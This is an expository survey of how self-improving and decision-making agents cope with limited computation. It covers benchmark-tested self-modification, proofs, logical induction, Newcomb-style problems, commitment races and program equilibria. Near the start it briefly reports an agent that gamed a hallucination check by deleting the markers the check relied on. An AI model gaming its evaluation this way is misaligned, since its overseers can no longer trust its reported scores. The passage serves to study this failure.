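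More tasks would reduce the noise but wouldn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for no longer making up results from tools they hadn't used. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the check relied on. A Gödel machine could fail in the same way if its utility function rewarded the score. But its designer would at least have had to define success for every case, including those no test covers. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) also cautions that benchmark gains don't establish safety, or improvement on other kinds of task.

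Later systems keep the tests but change what the tests measure or what the agent may edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants' results as well as its own. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers prove that knowing exactly how productive each line of descendants will be is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, they can only estimate this from the descendants tested so far. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which Zhang and colleagues had written by hand and kept fixed.

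Scores have continued to rise. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites results of 56.7% and then 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 93.3% on Polyglot. These systems use different language models, so the figures don't show how much of the rise comes from better self-modification. The same paper describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder to exploit, though the result still comes from a sample.

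*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) takes an approach between proofs and plain tests, using statistical guarantees to limit the chance of accepting a bad change. This can require a lot of testing. If an agent considers 80 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, about four will pass. To keep the chance of accepting even one below 5%, the agent must limit each change's chance of passing to about 0.06%. With that limit, it would need about 20,000 tasks per version to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, if it tests the two versions on separate tasks. Zhang and colleagues used at most 200 tasks in their SWE-bench run.

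### When a proof is worth the wait

A proof covers every case that its axioms describe, including untested ones, and a hundred proved changes are as safe as the axioms behind them. If 100 changes are accepted without proof and each has a 1% chance of doing serious damage, the chance that none of them does is only about 37%.

Whether searching for a proof is worth the delay depends mainly on how bad a mistake would be. In an invented example, a rewrite that has passed its tests gains 1 if it works but still has a 1% chance of causing a loss of *D*. Accepting it on the tests is worth 0.99 − 0.01*D*. The agent can instead search for a proof and keep its old code if the search fails. The search reduces the payoff by 0.1 and succeeds 30% of the time, so this option is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The agent should rely on the tests if *D* is below 79 and search for a proof if it is higher. With *D* at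 1,000, accepting the rewrite on the tests is worth about −9.

These figures assume that the axioms are true. If a proved rewrite still has one chance in 1,000 of causing the loss of 1,000, because the axioms misdescribe the hardware or the environment, the search is worth about −0.1 and the agent should keep its old code. The more harm a mistake would do, the surer the designer has to be of the axioms. A designer can be fairly sure of the axioms for a claim such as "this faster subroutine always returns the same output as the old one". Claims about how a language model will respond to a new tool have no such axioms, so the designer has to rely on tests.

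Waiting for a proof is also easier to justify when the agent has something good to do in the meantime. A self-improving program that finds no proof keeps running its existing code, so it loses only the computing time spent searching and any improvement it could have made.

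## Using probabilities for statements that are not yet proved

An agent that can't wait for a proof can give the unproved statement a probability and bet on that basis, as in the earlier choice about a remote digit of pi. Its uncertainty is logical uncertainty, which more thinking can reduce without any new observation. For example, someone who knows a program's code and input but hasn't had time to run it is logically uncertain about its output.

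### Why ordinary probability theory forbids it

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the statement φ that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. Because the definition of pi settles the digit, the rules of probability allow φ only a probability of 0 or 1, as with the binary digit in the earlier choice. A sensible probability for someone who hasn't computed the digit is about 10%, which breaks these rules whether or not the digit is a 7.

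The usual defence of the rules is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose the agent pays 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if φ is true. If φ is false, the ticket loses in every logically possible situation, so this single bet is a Dutch book.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking replied that only someone who has done the calculation can see that the loss is certain. He proposed judging bets by the possibilities the agent has not yet ruled out. By that standard the ticket is a fair gamble until the agent works out the digit. An agent may even know *A* and that *A* implies *B*, and still be unsure of *B* until it draws the inference.

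Haim Gaifman worked out a related idea for arithmetic in 2004. His agent assigns probabilities to a limited set of statements and has to respect only the implications it can establish using statements in that set. If the set contains "*N* is prime" and "*N* is not prime", their probabilities must add up to 1. A factorisation of *N* whose steps lie outside the set doesn't affect these probabilities until the agent enlarges the set to include them.

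Both proposals permit the 10%, but they also permit 1% and 99%. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that such proposals, which relax the rules until a proof is found, do not specify which probability to use before then.

### Prices that nobody can exploit

A simple proof search can give each statement a probability of 0 and change it to 1 when it finds a proof. This method eventually gets every theorem right, but a bettor who used it would lose money on each theorem until its proof was found. Garrabrant and colleagues use this kind of loss as a standard for judging probabilities.

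"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and *P_n*(φ) is its price on day *n*. A slow process proves theorems, and *D_n* is the set it has proved by day *n*. Traders are programs that buy and sell these shares. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some power of *n*.

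To value a trader's holdings on day *n*, consider every way of labelling statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with *D_n*. Each labelling *W* gives the holdings a value. With *T_i* for the trades of day *i*, the trader exploits the market if the set

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ W \text{ agrees with } D_n \right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means unlimited gains from a limited risk. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

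Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so these prices fail the test.

The test also restricts the prices of statements that no proof will ever settle. Suppose the system proves "φ or ψ" but cannot prove or refute either one alone. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5. At least one of the two statements is true, so the shares are worth at least $10 together. If the prices stayed there, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit.

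### How to compute the prices

The construction starts from a list of all efficiently computable traders and has three parts:

1. For each trader and each whole number *b*, make a copy that cuts back its trades whenever it could otherwise lose more than *b* dollars in total.
2. Multiply the trades of trader *k*'s copy with budget *b* by 2^(−*k*−*b*) and add them all up into one combined trader. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so only finitely many take part at a time.
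3. Each day, choose prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The third part is easy for a single statement with two traders. Suppose one trader buys 0.8 − *p* shares at price *p* and the other buys 0.2 − *p*, where a negative number means selling. If their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, the weighted purchases and sales cancel at a price of 0.6. The trader with more weight pulls the price closer to its estimate.

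When the market covers many statements, the demand for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices still balances the market, provided each trader's orders change continuously with the prices. Without continuity, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever it trades below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above, leaving no price at which the market balances. A trader whose orders change continuously must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. The prices of such sentences approach 50 cents over time.

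The combined trader's gains always stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. Its copies can lose at most $2 in total, because the sum of *b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*) over all *k* and *b* is 2. If any trader on the list exploited the market, one of its copies would gain without limit. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that gain, so its own gains would also be unlimited, which the choice of prices rules out.

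### What the prices are guaranteed to do

The price of every statement converges, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep making 20 cents by buying at 40 and selling at 60. In the limit, theorems have a price of $1, refutable statements have a price of $0, and the prices together obey the ordinary rules of probability.

Prices can become accurate long before the proofs arrive, which is more useful to an agent with a deadline. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to check input *n* is to run the program, which takes 2^*n* days. Let φ_*n* be the statement that the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that *P_n*(φ_*n*), the price of the *n*th statement on the *n*th day, approaches 1. If these prices kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share,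 wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 5 cents. If the prices have become accurate by day 100, the price of the 100th statement is right about 10^30 days before the proof.

The guarantee covers any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however hard they are to prove. When no efficient method can predict which statements are true, as seems to be the case for remote digits of pi, the probability assigned to each statement approaches the long-run frequency of true ones, which is 10% for "this digit is a 7".

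The same results apply to programs that may never stop. If a program can efficiently list programs that all stop, the probabilities of "this one stops" approach 1. They approach 0 for a list of programs that provably never stop. The probability of "it stops" remains above 0 for programs that run forever when the system can't prove that they do. But for these programs, the probability of "it stops within *f(n)* steps" approaches 0 for every computable function *f*. An agent that has to act by a certain time needs only the probability that a program stops within a given number of steps.

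For a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute, the price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose it fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share once the price dropped below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but it would own more and more shares. Since nothing ever refutes the statement, some labelling always makes every share worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

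### A decision that no proof will settle

In an invented example, an agent must choose between two contracts. Contract A pays 10 now, but the agent must pay back 30 if a certain program ever stops. Contract B pays 6. The program searches for a contradiction in the agent's own formal system. If the system proves only true statements, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system can't prove that the program runs forever.

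An agent that insists on proving a payoff for every action never chooses. An agent that bets treats the price *h* of "the program stops" as a probability, so contract A is worth

$$10 - 30h$$

At *h* = 0.1 that is 7, so the agent takes A. At *h* = 0.2 it is 4, so the agent takes B. The two contracts are equally good at *h* ≈ 0.13.

The program never stops, so A is the better contract. But the criterion doesn't determine where *h* settles. An agent whose price settles at 0.2 will take B and give up 4 every time it faces this choice, and it will never observe anything that reveals the mistake, because each day without a stop proves only that the program hasn't stopped yet. Requiring *h* to fall to 0 as these days accumulate would eventually correct this, and Garrabrant and colleagues list a property of this kind among those people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They also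 cite a proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable method can have it together with some other modest properties, so a better algorithm of the same general kind wouldn't help.

The difficulty largely disappears if the contract has an end date. If the agent must repay the 30 only when the program stops within 10^30 steps, the relevant price goes to 0 in every logical inductor, and A is eventually worth almost 10. An agent's gains and losses by a fixed date usually depend on statements with this kind of step limit. I therefore expect undecidable statements to cause less trouble in practice than decidable ones that are too slow to check.

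### Acting on the prices by a deadline

A logical inductor resembles an anytime algorithm, since an agent can use the current prices whenever it has to act. But on any given day, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives a nonzero price to only finitely many statements. A statement that no trader has traded yet has a price of 0, and its negation may also have a price of 0. An agent that treated these prices as probabilities would then be certain that both were false.

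The running time is a worse problem. To set the day's prices, the algorithm tries candidate lists of prices in turn, checking each against every way of labelling the traded statements true or false. With 100 statements, that is up to 2^100, or about 10^30, labellings per candidate. New traders also join slowly. If traders join in order of program length, one that needs a 100-bit program to detect a pattern may join only around day 10^30, and with a tiny weight. The designer can choose to admit only faster, simpler traders, which makes the prices faster to compute but leaves more patterns undetected.

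Even with unlimited hardware, the guarantees don't cover the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone replaces all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with zeros, the result is still a logical inductor. The same holds for any finite number of days, so a market can meet the criterion even if its prices are meaningless for the first million years.

No formula can supply the missing date either. Suppose a designer could compute, for any statement, a day after which its price stays within a chosen distance of its limit. For the statement "this program stops", the limit is 1 if the program stops. If it doesn't, and the system proves only true statements, the limit is below 1 by at least

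$$C \cdot 2^{-\kappa}$$

where *C* is a fixed positive constant and κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the statement. The designer could run the market until the price was close enough to its limit to tell the two cases apart, and would then have a general halting test, which Turing ruled out.

The algorithm also doesn't choose which statements to work on. An agent with ten seconds left and one statement that matters would want to spend all ten on that statement, but the market prices whatever its traders trade. Garrabrant and colleagues say they intend the algorithm as an ideal against which to design and judge practical methods, not for practical use.

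Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory can tell people at what odds to bet on a particular conjecture today, but that a theory can require an agent facing a long series of similar bets to learn to make them well. For a designer, the number of similar past cases therefore matters more than the elegance of the method.

### Actions the agent almost never takes

Assigning good probabilities to unproved statements is not enough to make good decisions. Scott Garrabrant has described two obstacles to building a decision theory on logical inductors, and the first concerns actions the agent doesn't take.

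Suppose an agent can take 5 or 10, and its utility is the amount divided by 10. It uses the market to estimate its utility conditional on each action, then takes the action with the higher estimate. These estimates come from conditional bets, which the market cancels and refunds if the condition turns out false. Now let one trader start with most of the money. It bets that the utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes 5 and 0 if the agent takes 10. The agent takes 5. The trader was right about 5 and gets a refund on 10, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The other traders can't afford to correct the estimate for 10, and the agent takes 5 forever.

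Spurious proofs cause much the same problem, because an agent that never tries an action can keep a false impression of it. In this simple case, a designer can prevent the mistake by making the probabilities consistent with everything already proved, including "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1". But the purpose of using probabilities was to handle payoffs that the agent can't prove in time.

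The usual remedy is exploration. The designer picks a small number ε, and the agent takes any action whose price, which is the market's probability that the agent will take it, has fallen below ε. The trader that bet on a utility of 0 for taking 10 now loses money whenever the agent takes 10, and in the long run the agent does so in all but a fraction ε of cases. The agent needs no random numbers to explore, because if traders could predict when it would explore, they would buy or sell until the price was back near ε.

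If the worst action yields 5 instead of 10, an agent that explores with ε at 1% loses only about 0.05 per decision. But if one of the actions would destroy the agent, the agent has a 63% chance of taking that action within 100 decisions. Lowering ε to one in a million makes this much less likely, but then the agent learns about a neglected action only about once in a million decisions.

What happens when an agent explores may also differ from what would happen if it chose the same action deliberately. Suppose that, in thousandths of a unit, the agent's utility is

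$$A + 100 \cdot P(A = 5)$$

where *A* is the amount it takes and *P* is the market's own probability, set before anyone knows whether the agent will explore. An agent that reliably took 5 would get close to 105. But whatever the market's probability is on a given day, taking 10 yields 5 more than taking 5, and this is all that exploration can reveal. The agent therefore learns to take 10. With ε at 1%, it usually ends up with about 11.

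In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposes an agent that learns both from what agents of the same design did and from what traders predicted. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that what an agent thinks would happen if it took an action should match what it expects given that it takes the action, because otherwise a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against it.

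The same essay concedes that conditional estimates lead to silly behaviour in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. If exploring counts as a bad reason, every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion, so the agent learns never to cross, although a deliberate crossing would be safe.

### No starting point to return to

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises when an agent would do better by ignoring something it has worked out. Suppose the agent knows the value of a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a powerful predictor doesn't know it yet. The agent again takes 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets up to 100, depending on how confident the predictor is that the agent would have taken 5 if the bit had been 0.

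The best plan is to take 10 when the bit is 1 and 5 when it is 0. If the predictor is sure the agent will follow this plan, the agent gets 110 in the first case and 5 in the second, an average of 57.5. But an agent that already knows the bit is 0 gains nothing by taking 5, so it takes 10. The predictor foresees this, and the agent gets only 10 in both cases. Before learning the bit, the agent would have wanted to commit to the better plan.

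Updateless decision theory handles such cases by choosing the whole plan using the probabilities the agent had before it learned anything. Those probabilities are easy to specify for an ordinary fact such as a coin toss. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its early probabilities can be arbitrary and its later ones already reflect the calculations that the agent would need to set aside.

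## Decisions that other agents predict

When one agent predicts another's choice, a longer calculation can change what the deciding agent's options are worth, because the predictor may respond to how that agent decides. Being able to calculate more can then leave the deciding agent worse off. In the problems so far, a longer calculation could use up an agent's time or money but could not change the value of its options.

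In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent can take a guaranteed 0.5 or a second option that yields 1 if the agent's own program would take the 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would take the 0.5 would know that the second option yields 1, and would switch to it. If it knew it would take the second option, it would know that this option yields 0, and would switch back. So no agent can know everything about this problem and also take the option it knows to be best. An agent with limited knowledge can learn from repeated offers that the second option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, and settle for 0.5.

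### A predictor that the agent can simulate

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. If it expects the agent also to take an open box with $1,000 in it, it leaves the closed box empty. Gary Drescher thought of a version in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, and Slepnev posted it in 2011 as *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about the agent's program. The result is as follows:

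1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the closed box is full.
2. If it is full, both boxes together pay $1,001,000 and the closed box alone pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, they pay $1,000 and $0.
3. Both boxes pay $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can work out steps 1 to 3 without running the simulation, so it leaves the closed box empty.
5. The agent gets $1,000.

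An agent too slow to simulate the predictor may still prove that the prediction will match its choice. It then compares $1,000,000 for taking only the closed box with $1,000 for taking both, chooses the closed box, and gets $999,000 more than the faster agent.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyzes Newcomb's problem for agents that search for proofs. It uses two formal systems, Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true. The predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

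Suppose the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a limited length, and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove that whatever the predictor proves is true, and that Peano arithmetic can prove the result of the agent's own finite calculation. It therefore proves that it takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it does, so taking one box leads to $1,000,000. As long as ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

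If the agent and the predictor swap systems, the predictor has the stronger axioms and a limit on proof length. The agent can run the predictor's whole search, so it can prove whether taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 or $1,000. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that the predictor's axioms are reliable, so the agent can't prove that the box would contain $1,000,000 if it took only that box. It therefore takes both boxes. The predictor proves this in advance, so the agent gets $1,000.

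A commenter points out that this agent doesn't know that the predictor's system is consistent, so taking both boxes may be right given what it knows. Even so, the agent's system proves that taking one box pays $0, but not that it pays $1,000,000. The agent has again concluded that an action pays badly only because it doesn't take that action.

### Choosing a policy early

The agent could avoid this loss by deciding how to choose before it looks at the prediction. Abram Demski describes a way to do so in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017). The agent runs a logical inductor, the betting market for unproved statements, for a short time *f(n)*, and uses its prices to pick a policy. A policy is a program that takes the prices from a much later day *n* and returns an action:

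$$\text{policy}_n = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\left[\,U \mid \text{policy} = p\,\right], \qquad \text{action}_n = \text{policy}_n(P_n)$$

Suppose the predictor runs its own market for a time *g(n)* that is longer than *f(n)* but shorter than *n*. When the agent picks its policy, it doesn't know what is in the closed box, but it can see that the predictor will respond to the policy. It therefore picks a policy of taking only the closed box, and the predictor has time to find this out. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the best policy is to take only that box slightly more than 95% of the time. This earns about $1,000,050 on average.

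Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because everything depends on *f*, and the theory gives no rule for choosing it. If *f* grows too fast, the agent already knows the prediction when it picks its policy, but if *f* grows slowly, the agent picks its policy using crude beliefs. Demski suggests log *n* as one possibility. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that runs its market for a million days would pick its policy using the prices from day 20. To use the prices from day 1,000, it would have to run the market for about 10^301 days.

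A policy can tell the agent to calculate for longer and act on the result, so choosing a policy early does no harm when later knowledge is safe to use. It does harm when the agent, relying on its early beliefs, misjudges which later knowledge to ignore. In an invented example, the agent initially assigns probability *q* to the predictor responding to its policy. Otherwise, someone filled or emptied the closed box without regard to the agent. If the open box holds $1,000, a policy of taking only the closed box gains $999,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second. It is better whenever *q* is above 0.001, so even a very rough estimate is enough. But if the open box holds $900,000, the policy gains $100,000 or loses $900,000, and *q* has to be above 0.9. An early market may be far too inaccurate to show whether it is.

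In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo suggests adding a stage in which the agent uses even earlier beliefs to decide how to pick the policy. Martín Soto replies that he and others tried versions of this. Extra stages protect better against learning too much, but they also make the choice depend more on a selector with very little information. Soto concludes that no general method can avoid this trade-off, because an agent already needs some information to know which information to ignore.

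Early selection also fails in Troll Bridge, the puzzle in which a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only to explore. Staying is worth 5, a safe crossing 10 and an explosion 0. Suppose the agent's system proved, by the time the agent picks its policy, that crossing leads to 0. The agent would then pick a policy of staying, so it would cross only when exploring, and crossing would lead to 0. The system can prove that a proof of the claim would make it true. By Löb's theorem, it then proves the claim, and the agent stops crossing. Demski argues that this happens eventually for every *f* that keeps growing. Paul Christiano doubted the argument in a comment, and Demski agreed that it needed a more careful check.

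### Racing to commit first

A player that commits early can also take advantage of one that calculates later. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game of Slepnev's in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing. One player is a person, and the other is an agent that can fully simulate that person. If the simulation shows the person writing 9, the agent's best reply is 1. A person who expects this will write 9 and get nine times as much as the agent, without calculating anything about it.

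But if both players settle on 9 before learning about each other, both get nothing. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences have a strong incentive to take this risk. In a game of Chicken, the driver who first throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. An agent is "first" if the other learns of its commitment before making one of its own, regardless of clock time. Thinking about the other agent can therefore be a disadvantage, because whoever understands the other's commitment first has to adapt to it.

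The danger remains even when both agents mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands, but use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war. In the number game, one player might insist on 6 because it did more of the work, while the other insists on an equal split of 5. Their demands total 11, so both get nothing.

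Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents who foresee this may commit before they know enough to do it well. They would all gain if they all waited, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. People face the same temptation, but a program can bind itself far more firmly by changing its own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem will be a big one.

There is no agreed solution. On 12 April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent should not simulate the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Four days later, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw and kept only a weaker claim, that the scheme stops a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. In the number game, the agents would then lose a little, rather than everything, when their demands add up to 11.

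### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can also use predictions to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so in a single game between ordinary players both defect and each gets 1.

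In some games, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. One example is two copies of "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", which cooperate with each other. But one extra space in either program makes both defect, as Oesterheld explains in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Players who write their programs independently therefore need a test that depends on what the other program does.

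A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Bárász and colleagues published it in 2014. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) attributes the idea to unpublished work by Slepnev. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although one would expect both searches to fail because each program seems to wait for the other. If the proof system they use proves that they cooperate, they find the proof and cooperate. This "if" statement can itself be proved in the system from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the system also proves that they cooperate.

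This FairBot has no limit on the length of the proofs it considers, so no computer can run it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives it a limit of *k* characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem to match. Write □_*n* *P* for "*P* has a proof of at most *n* characters" and ⊢ for "the system proves". For a statement *p(k)* about programs with limit *k*,

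$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\,\left(\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \Rightarrow p(k)\right), \text{ then for some } \hat{k},\ \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}:\ p(k)$$

The theorem requires *f(k)* to outgrow *E*(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*, where *E(n)* is the length of proof the system needs to verify that an *n*-character proof exists. Critch expects *E(n)* to be roughly proportional to *n* in practical theorem provers, in which case *f(k)* only has to outgrow log *k*. FairBot searches proofs of up to *k* characters, so its *f(k)* is *k*, which outgrows log *k*. If *p(k)* is the statement "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy", the theorem implies that the two cooperate for every *k* above some threshold.

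The proof can be this short because it doesn't repeat the searches step by step. A single argument of fixed length covers every search limit *k* above the threshold, and applying it to a particular *k* mainly adds the digits of *k*. Doubling *k* therefore lengthens the proof by about one binary digit, so the proof fits within the limit once *k* is large enough. Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked gave the right answer for a valid reason at first.

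The theorem limits the length of the proof but not the time it takes to find it. Even in billions of years, a blind search like the one described earlier covers only very short proofs, and the argument above is surely too long for it. A working FairBot would need a prover that finds this kind of argument more or less directly. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the threshold is.

Critch also shows that two different programs with different limits cooperate if each searches further when its opponent's code is longer. If *f* only has to outgrow log *k*, the extra allowance must grow slightly faster than the length of that code. This cooperation is far less fragile than cooperation based on a test for identical copies, because the programs may differ in style, language and limit.

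The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles the open question of what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot, a FairBot with a length limit. The idea of its transposition argument is to exchange "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, which turns each program into the other. Suppose there were a short enough proof that CupodBot cooperates. The exchange would turn it into an equally short proof that DupocBot defects. But DupocBot would find the first proof and cooperate, so a sound system would have proved something false. No such proof can exist, so DupocBot defects. CupodBot finds no proof of this and cooperates, so DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0.

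Such arguments depend on exactly how the system counts the length of a proof, so Duclaux and colleagues specify the system in full and check their results in Lean. Some of the results still depend on open questions about proof length.

### Simulating the opponent

A program can instead run its opponent's code and copy the opponent's move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move.

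When ε = 0.05 and the program plays a copy of itself, it cooperates immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise it simulates the copy, which also cooperates immediately with probability 0.05, and so on. The chain of simulations has no maximum length, but it ends with probability 1, after an average of 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations. It goes beyond 100 simulations about 0.6% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program before it copies that move, so both players always cooperate and get 3 each.

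Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates 5% of the time. The defector gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, and the program gets 0.95. The defector would have done much better by cooperating, for a payoff of 3. More generally, if the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, its expected payoff is

$$3\left[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,q\right] + (1 - q)$$

At ε = 0.05, this rises by 1.85 as *q* goes from 0 to 1. It no longer rises with *q* once ε reaches 2/3, because the program then copies its opponent too rarely to reward cooperation. With a smaller ε, the program loses less to defectors, but the chain of simulations is longer. At ε = 0.01, the program gets 0.99 against a defector and needs 99 simulations on average against a copy.

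Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulation in practice because it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent such as a large neural network. The program can still run the network and see what it does. The two methods compare as follows:

| | Proof search with a length limit | Simulation with ε = 0.05 |
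|---|---|---|
| Computation against a copy | enormous if the search is blind | 19 simulations on average |
| Halting | always, at the limit if not before | with probability 1 against a copy |
| Opponent that runs forever | finds no proof and defects | runs forever 95% of the time |
| Opponent too complex for proofs | defects | copies its simulated action |
| Payoff against a copy | 3 | 3 |
| Payoff against a constant defector | 1 | 0.95 |

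The amount of computation a simulation takes depends on the opponent. If a simulating program meets FairBot, it usually has to run FairBot's entire proof search. Oesterheld shows that these two programs cooperate, since the simulating program copies FairBot's move and Löb's theorem again supplies the proof. PrudentBot, a stricter relative of FairBot, also requires proof that its opponent usually defects against programs that always defect. A simulating program with ε = 0.05 does so 95% of the time, which meets a 90% threshold, but PrudentBot defects if its threshold is 99%.

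When running time counts, programmers may use neither method. Filan took part in a contest between short programs, where the rules disqualified any program that ran too long. Many entries just searched the opponent's code for text that signalled cooperation. He thought such checks were better than nothing for entrants who couldn't write a cleverer program, though a program can contain the right text and still defect.

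Suppose each of three programs cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, and the process has only about a 5% chance of ever ending. Simulating one randomly chosen player would start fewer simulations, but it may not reveal whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, all three players get 6 if they cooperate, and player 2 or player 3 can raise its own payoff to 11 by defecting. Player 1 can punish one of them. But if player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may only be responding to a defection by player 3.

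Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If this count, *T*, is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs with numbers removed from the front of the sequence, which gives each simulated program a smaller count, so no chain of simulations can be longer than *T*. The simulations also give the program a history of moves that shows who defected first. This way, programs can sustain any combination of average payoffs the players could reach together, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can't achieve everything that programs that compare code can.

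The method halts with probability 1, but it can be slow. If three programs repeat every simulation from scratch, a count of *T* leads to 4^*T* runs, which is about a million when *T* is 10. At ε = 0.05 the average number of runs is infinite, because the number of runs grows faster with *T* than the probability of a count of *T* falls. A machine that stored and reused each result would need only about 30 runs when *T* is 10.

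### When computation has a cost

Cooperation can become easier when computation lowers players' payoffs. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. The "tit for tat" strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires memory to count the rounds. In the paper's version, defecting in the last round gains 2. If players value each round 1% less than the one before and there are 500 rounds, that gain is worth about 0.013 at the start. If keeping count lowers a player's payoff by more than this, neither player can gain by switching when both play tit for tat.

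But the same kind of penalty for computation can leave a game with no equilibrium, meaning that whatever programs the players choose, at least one of them would gain by switching. Suppose the winner of rock-paper-scissors gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a draw. Without a penalty for computation, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass show that no equilibrium remains if a player loses 1 for using a program that always makes the same move and 2 for using one that randomises.

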